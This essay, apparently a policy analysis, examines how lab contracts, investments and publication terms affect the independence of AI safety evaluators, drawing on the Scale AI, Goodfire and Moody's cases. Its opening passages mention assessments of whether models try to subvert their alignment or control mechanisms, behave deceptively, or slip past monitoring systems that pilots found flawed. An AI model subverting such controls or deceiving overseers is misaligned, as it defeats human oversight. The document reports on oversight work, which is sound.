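OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has agreed to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It also intends to assess the company's monitoring systems. Goodfire will use its tools to study models' internal workings during training.

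The assessors have different financial arrangements. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. METR takes no money from AI companies. Apollo Research's general policy is to charge a fair market price and refuse fees that depend on the outcome. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* also rules out other grants or investments from companies Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. Few other evaluators have a policy that would stop a lab from becoming a shareholder.

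Goodfire's role is closer to a supplier's. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its findings and will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire had reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion. Anthropic is one of Goodfire's investors, so OpenAI was evidently willing to work with a company that its competitor partly owned.

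Most of the terms the assessors have described concern publication. Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even when that information is evidence for its conclusions, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Apollo Research can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

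Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can report which access requests OpenAI turned down and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access or redactions.

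None of the terms Transluce lists prevents it from working for another lab. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, so it could reject someone who was also working at Anthropic. This might discourage that person from accepting work at Anthropic, but it gives OpenAI no say over which other labs Transluce serves or whom it sends to them.

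OpenAI's rules for the pilots also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Disclosing a conflict doesn't restrict an assessor's other work, but a cooling-off period might. It could only delay an assessor from taking a job at a rival lab, or it could also bar them from doing evaluation work for the rival. If it covers evaluation work, the number of people it binds matters as much as its length.

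The table sorts the terms in both sets of agreements, and the proposals reported in October, by what they limit.

| Term or proposal | Work for rivals | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: OpenAI must approve any sharing of questions and answers | Limited, since Epoch AI can test rivals but not supply the data | Limited for the problems, not for scores |
| October proposal: no simultaneous work at two labs | Limited while the assessment lasts | No limit |
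| October proposal: lab employees watch evaluators | No direct limit | No direct limit |
| Transluce: OpenAI approves individual staff | No direct limit, but may discourage some staff from taking rivals' work | No limit |
| Cooling-off periods | Limited if they cover evaluation as well as employment | No limit |
| Apollo Research and Transluce: redaction of confidential information | No direct limit | Limited |
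| Apollo Research: OpenAI confirms what employees have said | No limit | Limited, unless Apollo Research can establish the finding independently |
| Transluce: no published results on internal-only models | No limit | Limited |

Restrictions on publication can still affect rivals a little. If Transluce finds a weakness in one of OpenAI's internal tests, other labs' tests may have the same weakness, and those labs would benefit from reading about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors published them. That delay is sensible when publication would help attackers, but it also lets OpenAI fix a fault before its competitors know to look for it.

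Ownership of new tests could matter more. Transluce may use some of its own tools at OpenAI, and its published terms don't specify who would own a test that its staff invented there. If Transluce owned the test, it could use it at other labs. If OpenAI owned it, or could treat it as confidential, the result could resemble FrontierMath, with Transluce free to serve rivals but unable to offer them its best work.

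### What critics object to

Critics of the November agreements have focused on what OpenAI lets the assessors see. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots.

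The assessors share some of these concerns. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research said the terms of its pilot fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, and its head of research, Alex Meinke, later complained that OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed.

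Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and can give each of them different terms. Different terms are reasonable when the tasks differ, since six people studying several stages of training need more access than a team reviewing one set of tests. But a lab that negotiates with each evaluator separately can offer better access to those that accept more restrictions. If those restrictions covered work for competitors, an evaluator that refused them might get a smaller job.

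OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and there is a process for them to get statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, which includes source code, training data and model checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training).

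This is a fair defence of a pilot, and the assessors have more access than outside evaluators have usually had. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of assessors but concluded that they did not fulfil Altman's promise. But OpenAI's answer and most of the complaints are about how much the assessors can learn. Little of the dispute so far has been about what the assessors are allowed to do for Anthropic or Google afterwards.

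Labs have been more flexible on publication than their early negotiating positions suggested. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic said it was not demanding such control in all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, while it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not seeking approval of whole reports.

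Anthropic gives established evaluators more freedom than new ones, so evaluators have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research stood by the findings in their report on the Hugging Face incident, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it.

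Bak-Coleman argues that the AEF-1 standard can't prevent the hope of future access from influencing an evaluation. The same hope could influence an evaluator's choice of customers. Transluce intends to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a fuller assessment, but the details are not settled. An evaluator in that position might put off a rival's request to avoid an awkward conversation about conflicts, even if its contract allowed the work. Nobody has reported that Transluce or any other assessor has done this. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter from evaluators that asks for broad access, independent control of findings, and protection from retaliation. That protection would help rivals only if it covered an evaluator's decision to work for a competitor.

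### When secrecy justifies a restriction

A lab has good reason to stop an evaluator from carrying the lab's training methods to a competitor. Even a careful evaluator could reveal them by accident. For example, an evaluator who had seen a technique work at OpenAI might ask Anthropic's engineers whether they had tried it, and the engineers would learn something valuable from the question alone. Without some protection, labs would probably show outsiders less.

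But a ban on working at two labs at once does little on its own to protect secrets, because evaluators still remember what they saw after an assessment ends. An evaluator who leaves OpenAI on Friday and starts at Anthropic on Monday is almost as risky as one who works at both. The ban would be much more effective with a cooling-off period after each assessment. The length of that period should depend on how quickly the information becomes outdated, which could take a few months for a model's test results and much longer for a training method.

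Secrecy can justify barring the people who saw the information from working with rivals for that time. It is a much weaker reason to restrict their colleagues, provided the evaluator can keep the two teams' information separate. A very small evaluator may struggle to do this. If it has only four people and they discuss everything, a lab could reasonably ask the whole organisation not to work with competitors, but rivals would then lose access to all of the evaluator's specialists.

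Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* distinguishes between protecting technical details and protecting a company from embarrassment. It suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to leave out of a public report. Such a reviewer could also decide whether a contract restricts an evaluator's other work more than is needed to protect the lab's secrets. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is less suitable, even if it is independent of the company's managers, because it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board and has no duty to consider what Google or Anthropic might lose.

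Confidentiality is a poor justification for FrontierMath's terms, because they kept most of the answers from every developer except OpenAI. OpenAI's better argument is that it paid for the problems and that buyers usually own the work they commission. That would justify keeping a private set of problems for its own research, but it is less persuasive for a benchmark that the public uses to compare OpenAI with its competitors.

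OpenAI might have accepted exclusive access to less of the benchmark. Epoch AI says that OpenAI fully supported the decision to keep some solutions from it, so at least part of the exclusive access was not essential to the deal. A future contract could withhold every solution in the public benchmark from the lab, which could commission a separate set for development if it wanted one.

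## Does a minority stake change whom an evaluator serves?

OpenAI restricted rivals' access to Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark by contract, without owning any part of Epoch. Meta and Anthropic have each bought shares in a company that tests or inspects models. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Meta's rivals began leaving Scale within days. In April 2025 Anthropic invested a reported $1 million in Goodfire, an interpretability firm, which studies models' internal workings. OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, tried to buy Goodfire and then invited it in.

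### What Scale sold

Scale mainly sold training data. It employed a network of people, from historians to scientists with doctorates, to produce the examples that models learn from, and a single annotation could cost up to $100. Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) puts Scale's 2024 revenue at $870 million, most of it from companies that build generative AI. Google, the largest customer, spent about $150 million, or 17% of the total.

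Evaluation was a sideline for Scale, which set up its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL) in November 2023. Six months later, SEAL began ranking models on private questions about coding, mathematics, following instructions and working in several languages. According to Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), Scale paid for the rankings and invited any developer to have a model tested. The rankings probably earned Scale little directly, but they advertised its experts to the labs that bought its data.

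Scale had a conflict of interest before Meta invested, because it was ranking its own customers. But its customers included most of the big labs, and Meta, a customer since 2019, was only one of them.

Most of the business at risk in June 2025 was training data, so the Scale case is only a partial guide to evaluators. It is most relevant to confidential testing before a model's release. Scale's customers often gave it proprietary data and prototype products, and a lab that lets an outsider test an unreleased model takes a similar risk. Public rankings require much less trust, because an evaluator can pay to use a model once it is on sale.

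### What "non-voting" meant

Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) describes Meta's shares as a minority non-voting stake that valued Scale at more than $29 billion, about twice its previous valuation. Non-voting shares are a common way to protect an evaluator's independence. But Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's new superintelligence lab and kept a seat on Scale's board. Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* reports, citing one person familiar with the terms, that Meta would transfer its voting rights to Wang, who did not have voting control before the deal.

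Both descriptions can be right only if the shares carried votes that Meta could not cast. Scale's investors received Meta's money as a dividend and kept an interest in the company, so adding a shareholder with no votes would not have changed the balance of power among them, and Wang would still have lacked control. If Meta's shares carried ordinary votes and Wang could cast all of them, he would have had 49% of the votes and needed only a little over one percentage point more from his own shares for a majority. Newcomer described the deal before it closed, so the final terms may have been different.

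If Newcomer's source was right, Wang, a senior Meta employee, gained the power to choose Scale's directors, and through them its managers. As a director, he would still have owed loyalty to Scale's other shareholders, and any shares he kept would have lost value if customers left. But his salary and prospects now depended on Meta, and in the earlier foreclosure model, paying the person in charge to refuse rivals can cost a lab less than paying the company. Much would depend on whether Meta could tell him how to vote, and whether he would keep the votes if he left Meta.

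Even if Wang controlled the votes, Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, ran its daily business as interim chief executive. Only about ten of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees went to Meta with Wang. None of the reports on the deal describes Wang using votes or a board seat to influence which customers Scale served.

### Priority for Meta, and promises to everyone else

*Meta Befriends Scale AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says without citing a source that the deal gave Meta "priority access" to Scale's data operations. Droege denied this in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (1 July 2025), saying that Meta had no preferential access to anything and that Scale would support it like any other customer.

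Meta intended to buy more from Scale. Its spokesperson told Axios that the two companies would "deepen the work we do together" on data for AI models. When experts are scarce, a bigger order can have a similar effect to priority access. If Scale had 50 suitable chemists and Meta booked 40 of them for three months, Google would have to share the other ten with everyone else, even if both companies had the same contract terms.

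Scale's promises to its other customers were mostly about confidentiality. On 18 June, Lennon and Levinson (2025) wrote in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* that Scale would not merge its operations with Meta's or give Meta access to its internal systems or customers' confidential information. If Scale kept SEAL's private questions on those systems, the promise covered those questions too. Droege wrote in a letter that Scale remained "unequivocally, an independent company" and that its commitment to protecting customers' data had not changed.

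Droege also told customers that Scale remained committed to working with them, which is the closest these statements come to a promise about rivals' access. The commitment included no terms for prices, delivery dates or the allocation of experts, so a rival that Scale gave lower priority would have struggled to show that Scale had broken it.

### Rivals left of their own accord

Two days after Axios reported that the deal was final, Reuters reported that Google planned to cut ties with Scale. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million in 2025, equal to 23% of Scale's 2024 revenue. It had already talked to several of Scale's competitors that week. Other customers were also leaving, though not all because of Meta.

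| Customer | What it did in June 2025 | Whether it had started earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Planned to move all its key contracts elsewhere | It had been adding other suppliers for more than a year, but decided to leave after Meta's move |
| OpenAI | Confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale | Yes, by its own account and according to Reuters' sources |
| Microsoft | Was backing away | Not reported |
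| xAI | Was looking to leave, according to one source | Not reported |

OpenAI's departure is weak evidence about the stake's effect. Just after the deal, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said OpenAI would keep working with Scale because it didn't want to "ice the ecosystem" whenever an acquisition happened. Within days, OpenAI confirmed that it was leaving. A spokesperson said it had begun winding down the work before Meta invested, because it needed more specialised data than Scale could provide (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). Reuters had already heard from its own sources that OpenAI pulled back months earlier, which supports the spokesperson's explanation, even though it sounds like a convenient way to avoid blaming Meta. Scale also supplied only a small part of OpenAI's data.

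Google's decision is much better evidence. Google had already been using several suppliers without leaving Scale, which is a normal precaution for a company spending $200 million a year on a service. According to Reuters' sources, Meta's moves that week led Google to try to end all its key contracts with Scale.

Five sources told Reuters that Meta's competitors feared exposing their research priorities and plans to Meta. They were not worried that Scale would turn them away. In every departure that Reuters and Metz report, the customer chose to withdraw, while Scale was publicly asking customers to stay. Neither reports that Scale refused a rival's order, delayed it or charged more for it.

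However, the absence of a known refusal is weak evidence of what Scale would have done, because Google began looking for replacements within days of the news and Scale had little opportunity to treat it badly. Customers who stayed might have received worse service a year later, or the same service.

Rivals' departures can also make a later refusal more likely, because an investor that controls the supplier has little left to lose by refusing to serve rivals once most of them have taken their business elsewhere. Fear of losing rivals' trust can therefore restrain a supplier much better before an investment than after rivals have left.

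Meta evidently expected some of this. According to Newcomer, Meta argued that its own sales team could more than replace the lost business by selling Scale's services to other companies. The losses could still be large. Newcomer reports that people had expected Scale's revenue to reach $2 billion in 2025, and Meta's price valued the company at about 14.5 times that. If permanently losing Google's $200 million reduced Scale's value at the same rate, the company would lose $2.9 billion in value, and Meta's 49% stake would lose $1.4 billion. That estimate is probably too high, because part of the price was for Wang, but even a third of it would be a substantial loss on a $14.3 billion investment.

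Rivals could leave Scale quickly because they had alternatives. The head of Handshake, a competitor of Scale, told Reuters that demand had "tripled overnight", and the head of Labelbox expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year. Both had reason to exaggerate, but their companies clearly did offer alternatives. A lab that distrusts one of the two or three teams able to test for biological weapons skills has fewer choices. It might stay with that team but share less with it, so an investor's stake could make the tests worse even if the evaluator kept all its clients.

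### SEAL kept ranking other labs' models

Scale kept evaluating models after some of their developers left as data customers. Its head of research, Liu (2025), wrote in *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards* that SEAL had introduced 15 benchmarks during the year and published more than 450 evaluations of more than 50 models. Those totals include the five months before the deal, but most of the models must have come from other developers, because Meta released far fewer than 50 in 2025.

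By the following spring, OpenAI was recommending SWE-Bench Pro, one of Scale's coding benchmarks, in place of the older SWE-Bench Verified, according to *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026). It did so even though it had stopped buying training data from Scale. A lab can cite a published benchmark without showing Scale its research plans, but it would have to show much more when ordering training data. This suggests that a developer's stake makes rivals much warier of giving an evaluator secrets than of using its tests.

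Liu's totals don't show how Meta's models fared, though those results would be evidence more about lenient scoring than about rivals' access. Meta's Llama 4 models had fallen short of expectations in April 2025, so a sudden rise on SEAL alone would have looked odd. Comparing Meta's positions on SEAL with its positions in rankings that no lab partly owns would help check for leniency.

SEAL's rules left Scale some discretion over rivals' access. A developer could record the questions during a test, so the rules at SEAL's launch allowed a model into a ranking only if its developer had not already had a model tested on those questions. Scale could make an exception for a major model release if it thought the risk was low, and show the result greyed out with a warning.

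This is a sensible precaution against memorised answers, and it applies equally to Meta. But Scale decides when to write new questions and when to make exceptions. If it replaced a question set just before Meta released a model, Meta's result would appear normally, while a rival that launched a second model a few months later might have its result shown in grey. Neither Liu nor the press coverage of the deal suggests that this happened. A published timetable for new questions would make it harder.

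Scale's business survived Meta's investment. Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that revenue in 2025 was just under $1 billion, up to 15% more than in 2024 but about half of what Newcomer says people had expected. Rivals' departures may not explain the whole gap, since data labelling was also becoming more competitive. It is also hard to tell from the annual figure what happened after June, because it includes more than five months before the deal and probably extra orders from Meta after it.

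Droege, who was still interim chief executive in May 2026, shifted investment from data labelling to helping companies such as Ernst & Young, Paramount and Cisco build their own AI applications. This makes Scale less dependent on the labs. It also gives Scale a reason to keep testing every leading model, because these companies need to know which one works best.

### Anthropic's small stake in Goodfire

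Goodfire's tools let a developer trace a model's unwanted behaviour to its source and change it. In April 2025 it raised $50 million in a round led by the venture firm Menlo Ventures. Anthropic joined the round, making its first direct investment in another company, according to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the time that interpretability was among the best ways to turn opaque neural networks into systems that people can understand and steer.

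Anthropic invested only $1 million in Goodfire, according to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, in which the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarizes reporting by The Information. That was 2% of the money raised, and the investors in the round together bought only part of the company, so Anthropic's direct stake must have been well below 2%. If they bought a fifth of Goodfire, for example, Anthropic got 0.4%.

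Later investors have probably reduced Anthropic's share. Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026). If that valuation included the new money, the new shares made up 12% of the company, and a 0.4% stake would have shrunk to about 0.35%. Even if OpenAI had then bought Goodfire for $5 billion, Anthropic would have received about $18 million, which is trivial for a company its size.

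Silicon Valley Daily does not name Anthropic among the investors in the February round, although its list ends with "others". An investor that sits out a round normally keeps its existing shares. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* still described Goodfire as "Anthropic-backed" in November 2026, so Anthropic probably still owned its stake then, though neither company has confirmed this.

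The rights attached to the stake are less clear than its size. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* mentions no board seat, veto or exclusive licence for Anthropic. In it, Goodfire calls its platform "model-agnostic", meaning not built for any one company's models, and says it plans to work with frontier developers in general. Such announcements rarely list an investor's rights, but an investor who put in 2% of the round would normally have very few.

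Anthropic also had a less direct link to Goodfire through Menlo. Goodfire's earlier seed funding came partly from the Anthology Fund, which Menlo and Anthropic lead together, and a Menlo partner joined Goodfire's board in 2025. The partner has a duty to Goodfire, not Anthropic, but someone whose firm runs a fund with Anthropic might hear Anthropic's views more often than OpenAI's. If Anthropic had any influence over Goodfire, it more likely came from this relationship than from owning a fraction of 1% of the shares.

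None of this kept Goodfire from working for OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. In November 2026, Goodfire agreed to send researchers into OpenAI to monitor training runs and look for faults that other monitoring might miss. Mother Jones found the description of Goodfire's assignment the vaguest of the four that OpenAI announced that day, but the work clearly helps OpenAI build its models. If Goodfire had refused, OpenAI would have lost that help as well as an endorsement.

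Goodfire's work for OpenAI is the clearest known example of a firm serving its investor's competitor, but it is an easy test, because even people who worry a lot about labs' investments would expect a firm in Goodfire's position to accept the work. Anthropic had no apparent control over Goodfire, so to get Goodfire to refuse, it would have had to pay more than the OpenAI work was worth, including any later sales to OpenAI.

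OpenAI's willingness is more informative, because OpenAI had to trust a company that a competitor partly owned. However, OpenAI could limit what Goodfire's staff took away. In a trial that summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and that the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises". OpenAI also planned a secure on-site environment for the November assessments. Google had much less control over what it sent to Scale, where Scale's own workers handled customers' data.

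### OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire

OpenAI approached Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while investigating security incidents caused by its own models. According to IT之家, Sam Altman took part in the talks, and a senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or working together another way. The price would have been more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

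The talks did not lead to a purchase. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several developers. OpenAI announced the embedded assessment a few months later.

A possible buyer can influence a company without owning any of it. If Goodfire's owners thought the company was worth its February valuation on its own, a sale for $5 billion would earn them an extra $3.75 billion. Suppose that turning away one of OpenAI's rivals would cost Goodfire $30 million, as in the earlier illustration. Goodfire would still come out ahead if the refusal raised the chance of a sale by more than

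$30 million / $3,750 million = 0.8 percentage points.

Goodfire's managers could have reason to shut out OpenAI's rivals without any promise or request from OpenAI. They would only need to believe that a buyer would prefer a company whose best tools its competitors had never used. Disclosure rules would miss this incentive because no money has changed hands, and a ban on labs' shareholdings would miss it too. Klein and Leffler's model of repeat business suggests the same danger, since reputation is a weak restraint on owners who expect to sell soon.

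But a company that hopes for a buyout may also have good reasons to serve every lab. If Anthropic and Google both relied on Goodfire's tools, OpenAI might pay more for the company because it could then cut them off. A company with several lab customers also has several possible buyers, who can bid against each other. In both cases, Goodfire would do best by serving all the labs until the sale, and rivals would have more to fear from the new owner than from the current managers.

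Goodfire's reported reasons for staying independent also count against the worry that it would shut out rival developers. If its managers really thought that selling to several developers was worth more than $5 billion, they had nothing extra to gain by selling the company at that price, and turning rivals away would have damaged the business they had just chosen to keep. They could change their minds if revenue disappointed or OpenAI offered more. Mowshowitz thought the reported refusal revealed something about Goodfire's motives but left readers to decide what.

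Goodfire also has income and prospects outside the labs. It has worked with the Mayo Clinic, the Arc Institute and Prima Mente on scientific models, and used its methods on one of Prima Mente's models to identify a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. Its managers would find it easier to disappoint a lab if hospitals and drug researchers provided enough of its revenue, but Goodfire doesn't publish how much they provide.

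For now, OpenAI can watch Goodfire's tools at work on its own training runs, which is a good way to decide whether to make another offer. Goodfire would want to impress OpenAI and might send its best people. Because there are only so many interpretability researchers, Anthropic or Google could then get a weaker team, even though Goodfire had refused nobody.

### Why the two cases are hard to compare

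Meta's rivals stopped working with a company that Meta partly owned, but a rival of Anthropic hired a company that Anthropic partly owned. The two investments differed in several ways, any of which could explain why the rivals acted differently.

| | Meta and Scale AI | Anthropic and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| Amount invested | About $14.3 billion | Reportedly $1 million |
| Share of the company | 49% | Well below 2% |
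| Votes | Reportedly passed to Wang, who works for Meta | No special rights reported |
| Movement of staff | The chief executive and about ten others went to the investor | No move to the investor reported as part of the deal |
| What rivals had to share | Data and prototypes, sent to Scale | Models and training runs, examined inside OpenAI |
| Rivals' alternatives | Several other data suppliers | Few outside firms with comparable tools |
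| Known response | Google and others left | OpenAI tried to buy the firm, then hired it |

Wang's move to Meta could have driven Google away even if Meta had bought no shares. As Scale's chief executive, he would have known a good deal about what the big labs were ordering, and those orders can reveal what a lab is trying to teach its models. Promises about Scale's computer systems could not remove that knowledge. The large stake gave rivals another reason to leave, because it gave Meta a lasting interest in Scale and a say, at least through Wang, in who ran it.

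Labs often combine the two. Axios compares the deal with Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection and Google's with Character.AI, in which the big company hired the start-up's leaders and paid its investors without buying the whole business. The effect of shares alone is hard to estimate from deals like these.

People moving between firms may matter for Goodfire too. Its co-founder Tom McGrath helped found DeepMind's interpretability team, and its researcher Lee Sharkey co-founded Apollo Research, which is now also working inside OpenAI. Cammarata started OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic. OpenAI may have trusted Goodfire partly because it knew Cammarata, and OpenAI's rivals may worry that Cammarata will one day return there.

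The effect of ownership alone would be easier to see if a lab held a large passive stake in an evaluator, had no allies with votes there, and exchanged no staff with it. The reverse case would also be useful. If Anthropic hired Goodfire's chief executive while keeping its tiny stake, and OpenAI then ended the assessment, that would suggest that Google left Scale more because Meta hired Wang than because Meta bought 49% of the company.

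## How well does reputation restrain evaluators?

The Scale and Goodfire cases show how rivals react to a lab's investment, but they are little evidence of whether fear of losing trust keeps a partly owned evaluator fair. Credit rating agencies are a better test. They sell opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay, and those opinions are worth little unless investors trust them. Two or three agencies often rate the same bond, so researchers can tell when one is unusually generous.

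### Moody's and its shareholders' other companies

In October 2000, Dun & Bradstreet spun off the rating agency Moody's as a listed company. Throughout the next decade, its large shareholders included two investment firms, Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, which owned 16.4% on average, and Davis Selected Advisors, which owned 6.9%. Both also owned shares in companies whose bonds Moody's rated. *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) found that Moody's rated the bonds of the two firms' important holdings more favourably than its competitors S&P and Fitch did.

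Their 2015 working paper, *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, covers 9,550 bonds that 972 companies issued between 2001 and 2010. The figures in the published version may differ a little. For each bond, the economists compared Moody's rating with S&P's, since anything that made the bond safer should have affected both. Only two shareholders, Berkshire and Davis, had held 5% or more of Moody's for three years. The economists counted a bond as related to Moody's if its issuer made up at least 0.25% of either shareholder's portfolio, and 927 bonds qualified.

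Relative to S&P, Moody's rated the related bonds 0.467 of a notch higher than other bonds, after allowing for differences such as the issuer's size and debt. A notch is the smallest step on the rating scale, such as from Aa2 to Aa1. A one-notch advantage lowered a bond's interest rate by 0.26 percentage points, so 0.467 of a notch saved the issuer of an average $325 million bond about $400,000 a year. When both agencies made the same downgrade to a related bond, Moody's made it 71 days later than S&P, but their timing did not differ for upgrades.

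Moody's had not favoured the same issuers before its listing, and the related companies were no less likely to default than their relative ratings implied. This is evidence against the explanation that Berkshire and Davis simply picked good companies. Commercial pressure is harder to rule out, because the listing brought that as well as new shareholders. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014), in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, found that Moody's became more generous overall after 2000, especially to clients with whom it had a greater conflict of interest. The best evidence that ownership also mattered is that the ratings advantage grew with the size of the shareholders' stakes in the issuer, and was greater for Berkshire's companies than for Davis's. A later study, *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, estimates how Moody's would have rated Berkshire's companies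 without the listing, and also finds a lasting inflation of their ratings.

Berkshire was in much the same position as a lab with a minority stake in an evaluator. It owned far less than half of Moody's and did not run its daily business, but it could gain from how Moody's treated particular companies. Moody's also had the usual safeguards. It told the Financial Times that share ownership had "absolutely no bearing" on its ratings and that it kept its analysts' work separate from its commercial side.

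The earlier economic argument was that independent managers never favour an investor who offers them nothing. The Moody's results suggest this is too optimistic when the favour does the evaluator very little harm. There is no evidence that Berkshire or Davis asked for anything, and they had little reason to, since a shareholder with 10% of a company that saved $400,000 a year would gain $40,000 a year. Kedia and colleagues point out that the shareholders' holdings were public, that issuers had an incentive to mention them, and that former employees had described a culture that rewarded compliant analysts. An analyst could have guessed, without instruction, what would please the owners of Moody's.

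But these results are about lenient ratings, which please a paying client as well as the shareholder, whereas refusing a rival loses the evaluator a client's fees. The nearest equivalent to disadvantaging a rival lab would be harsher ratings for direct competitors of Berkshire's companies, which Kedia and colleagues did not test. Their work is therefore a good reason to worry about small favours to an investor, such as an earlier testing slot, but a weak reason to expect evaluators to refuse its rivals.

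In April 2009 Moody's cut Berkshire's own rating by two notches, from Aaa to Aa2, as McIntyre (2009) reported in *Buffett & Berkshire*. This is still consistent with the average tilt of half a notch, which was inconspicuous because it was spread over hundreds of bonds. Other agencies had already put Berkshire on watch, so a special favour to Moody's largest shareholder would have been conspicuous. Investors gave the related bonds the same discount on interest as other bonds with a higher Moody's rating, so they apparently did not notice the tilt, and Moody's was not penalised for it.

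Regulators have sometimes responded to this kind of ownership by restricting what an agency may rate. In 1984 the Federal Reserve told Security Pacific Bank that the rating agency Duff and Phelps would have to stop issuing public ratings if the bank bought it. The European Union later considered barring agencies from rating any shareholder that owned 10% or more of them. A similar rule for AI would stop an evaluator from giving inflated ratings to a lab that owned part of it, but the evaluator could still turn away that lab's competitors.

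### When borrowers began to pay

Moody's and S&P once made their money by charging investors to read their ratings. Moody's started charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year gap to measure the effect of the change on corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

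When only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers too, in July 1974, its ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. S&P had as much reputation to lose after the switch as before, but its ratings still rose. Consistent with this, auditors in the Gujarat experiment reported less favorably on factories when the factories no longer paid them.

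When labs pay for their own evaluations, the evaluator has a reason to score them leniently. But it also has a reason to accept rival labs, because every lab is a potential customer.

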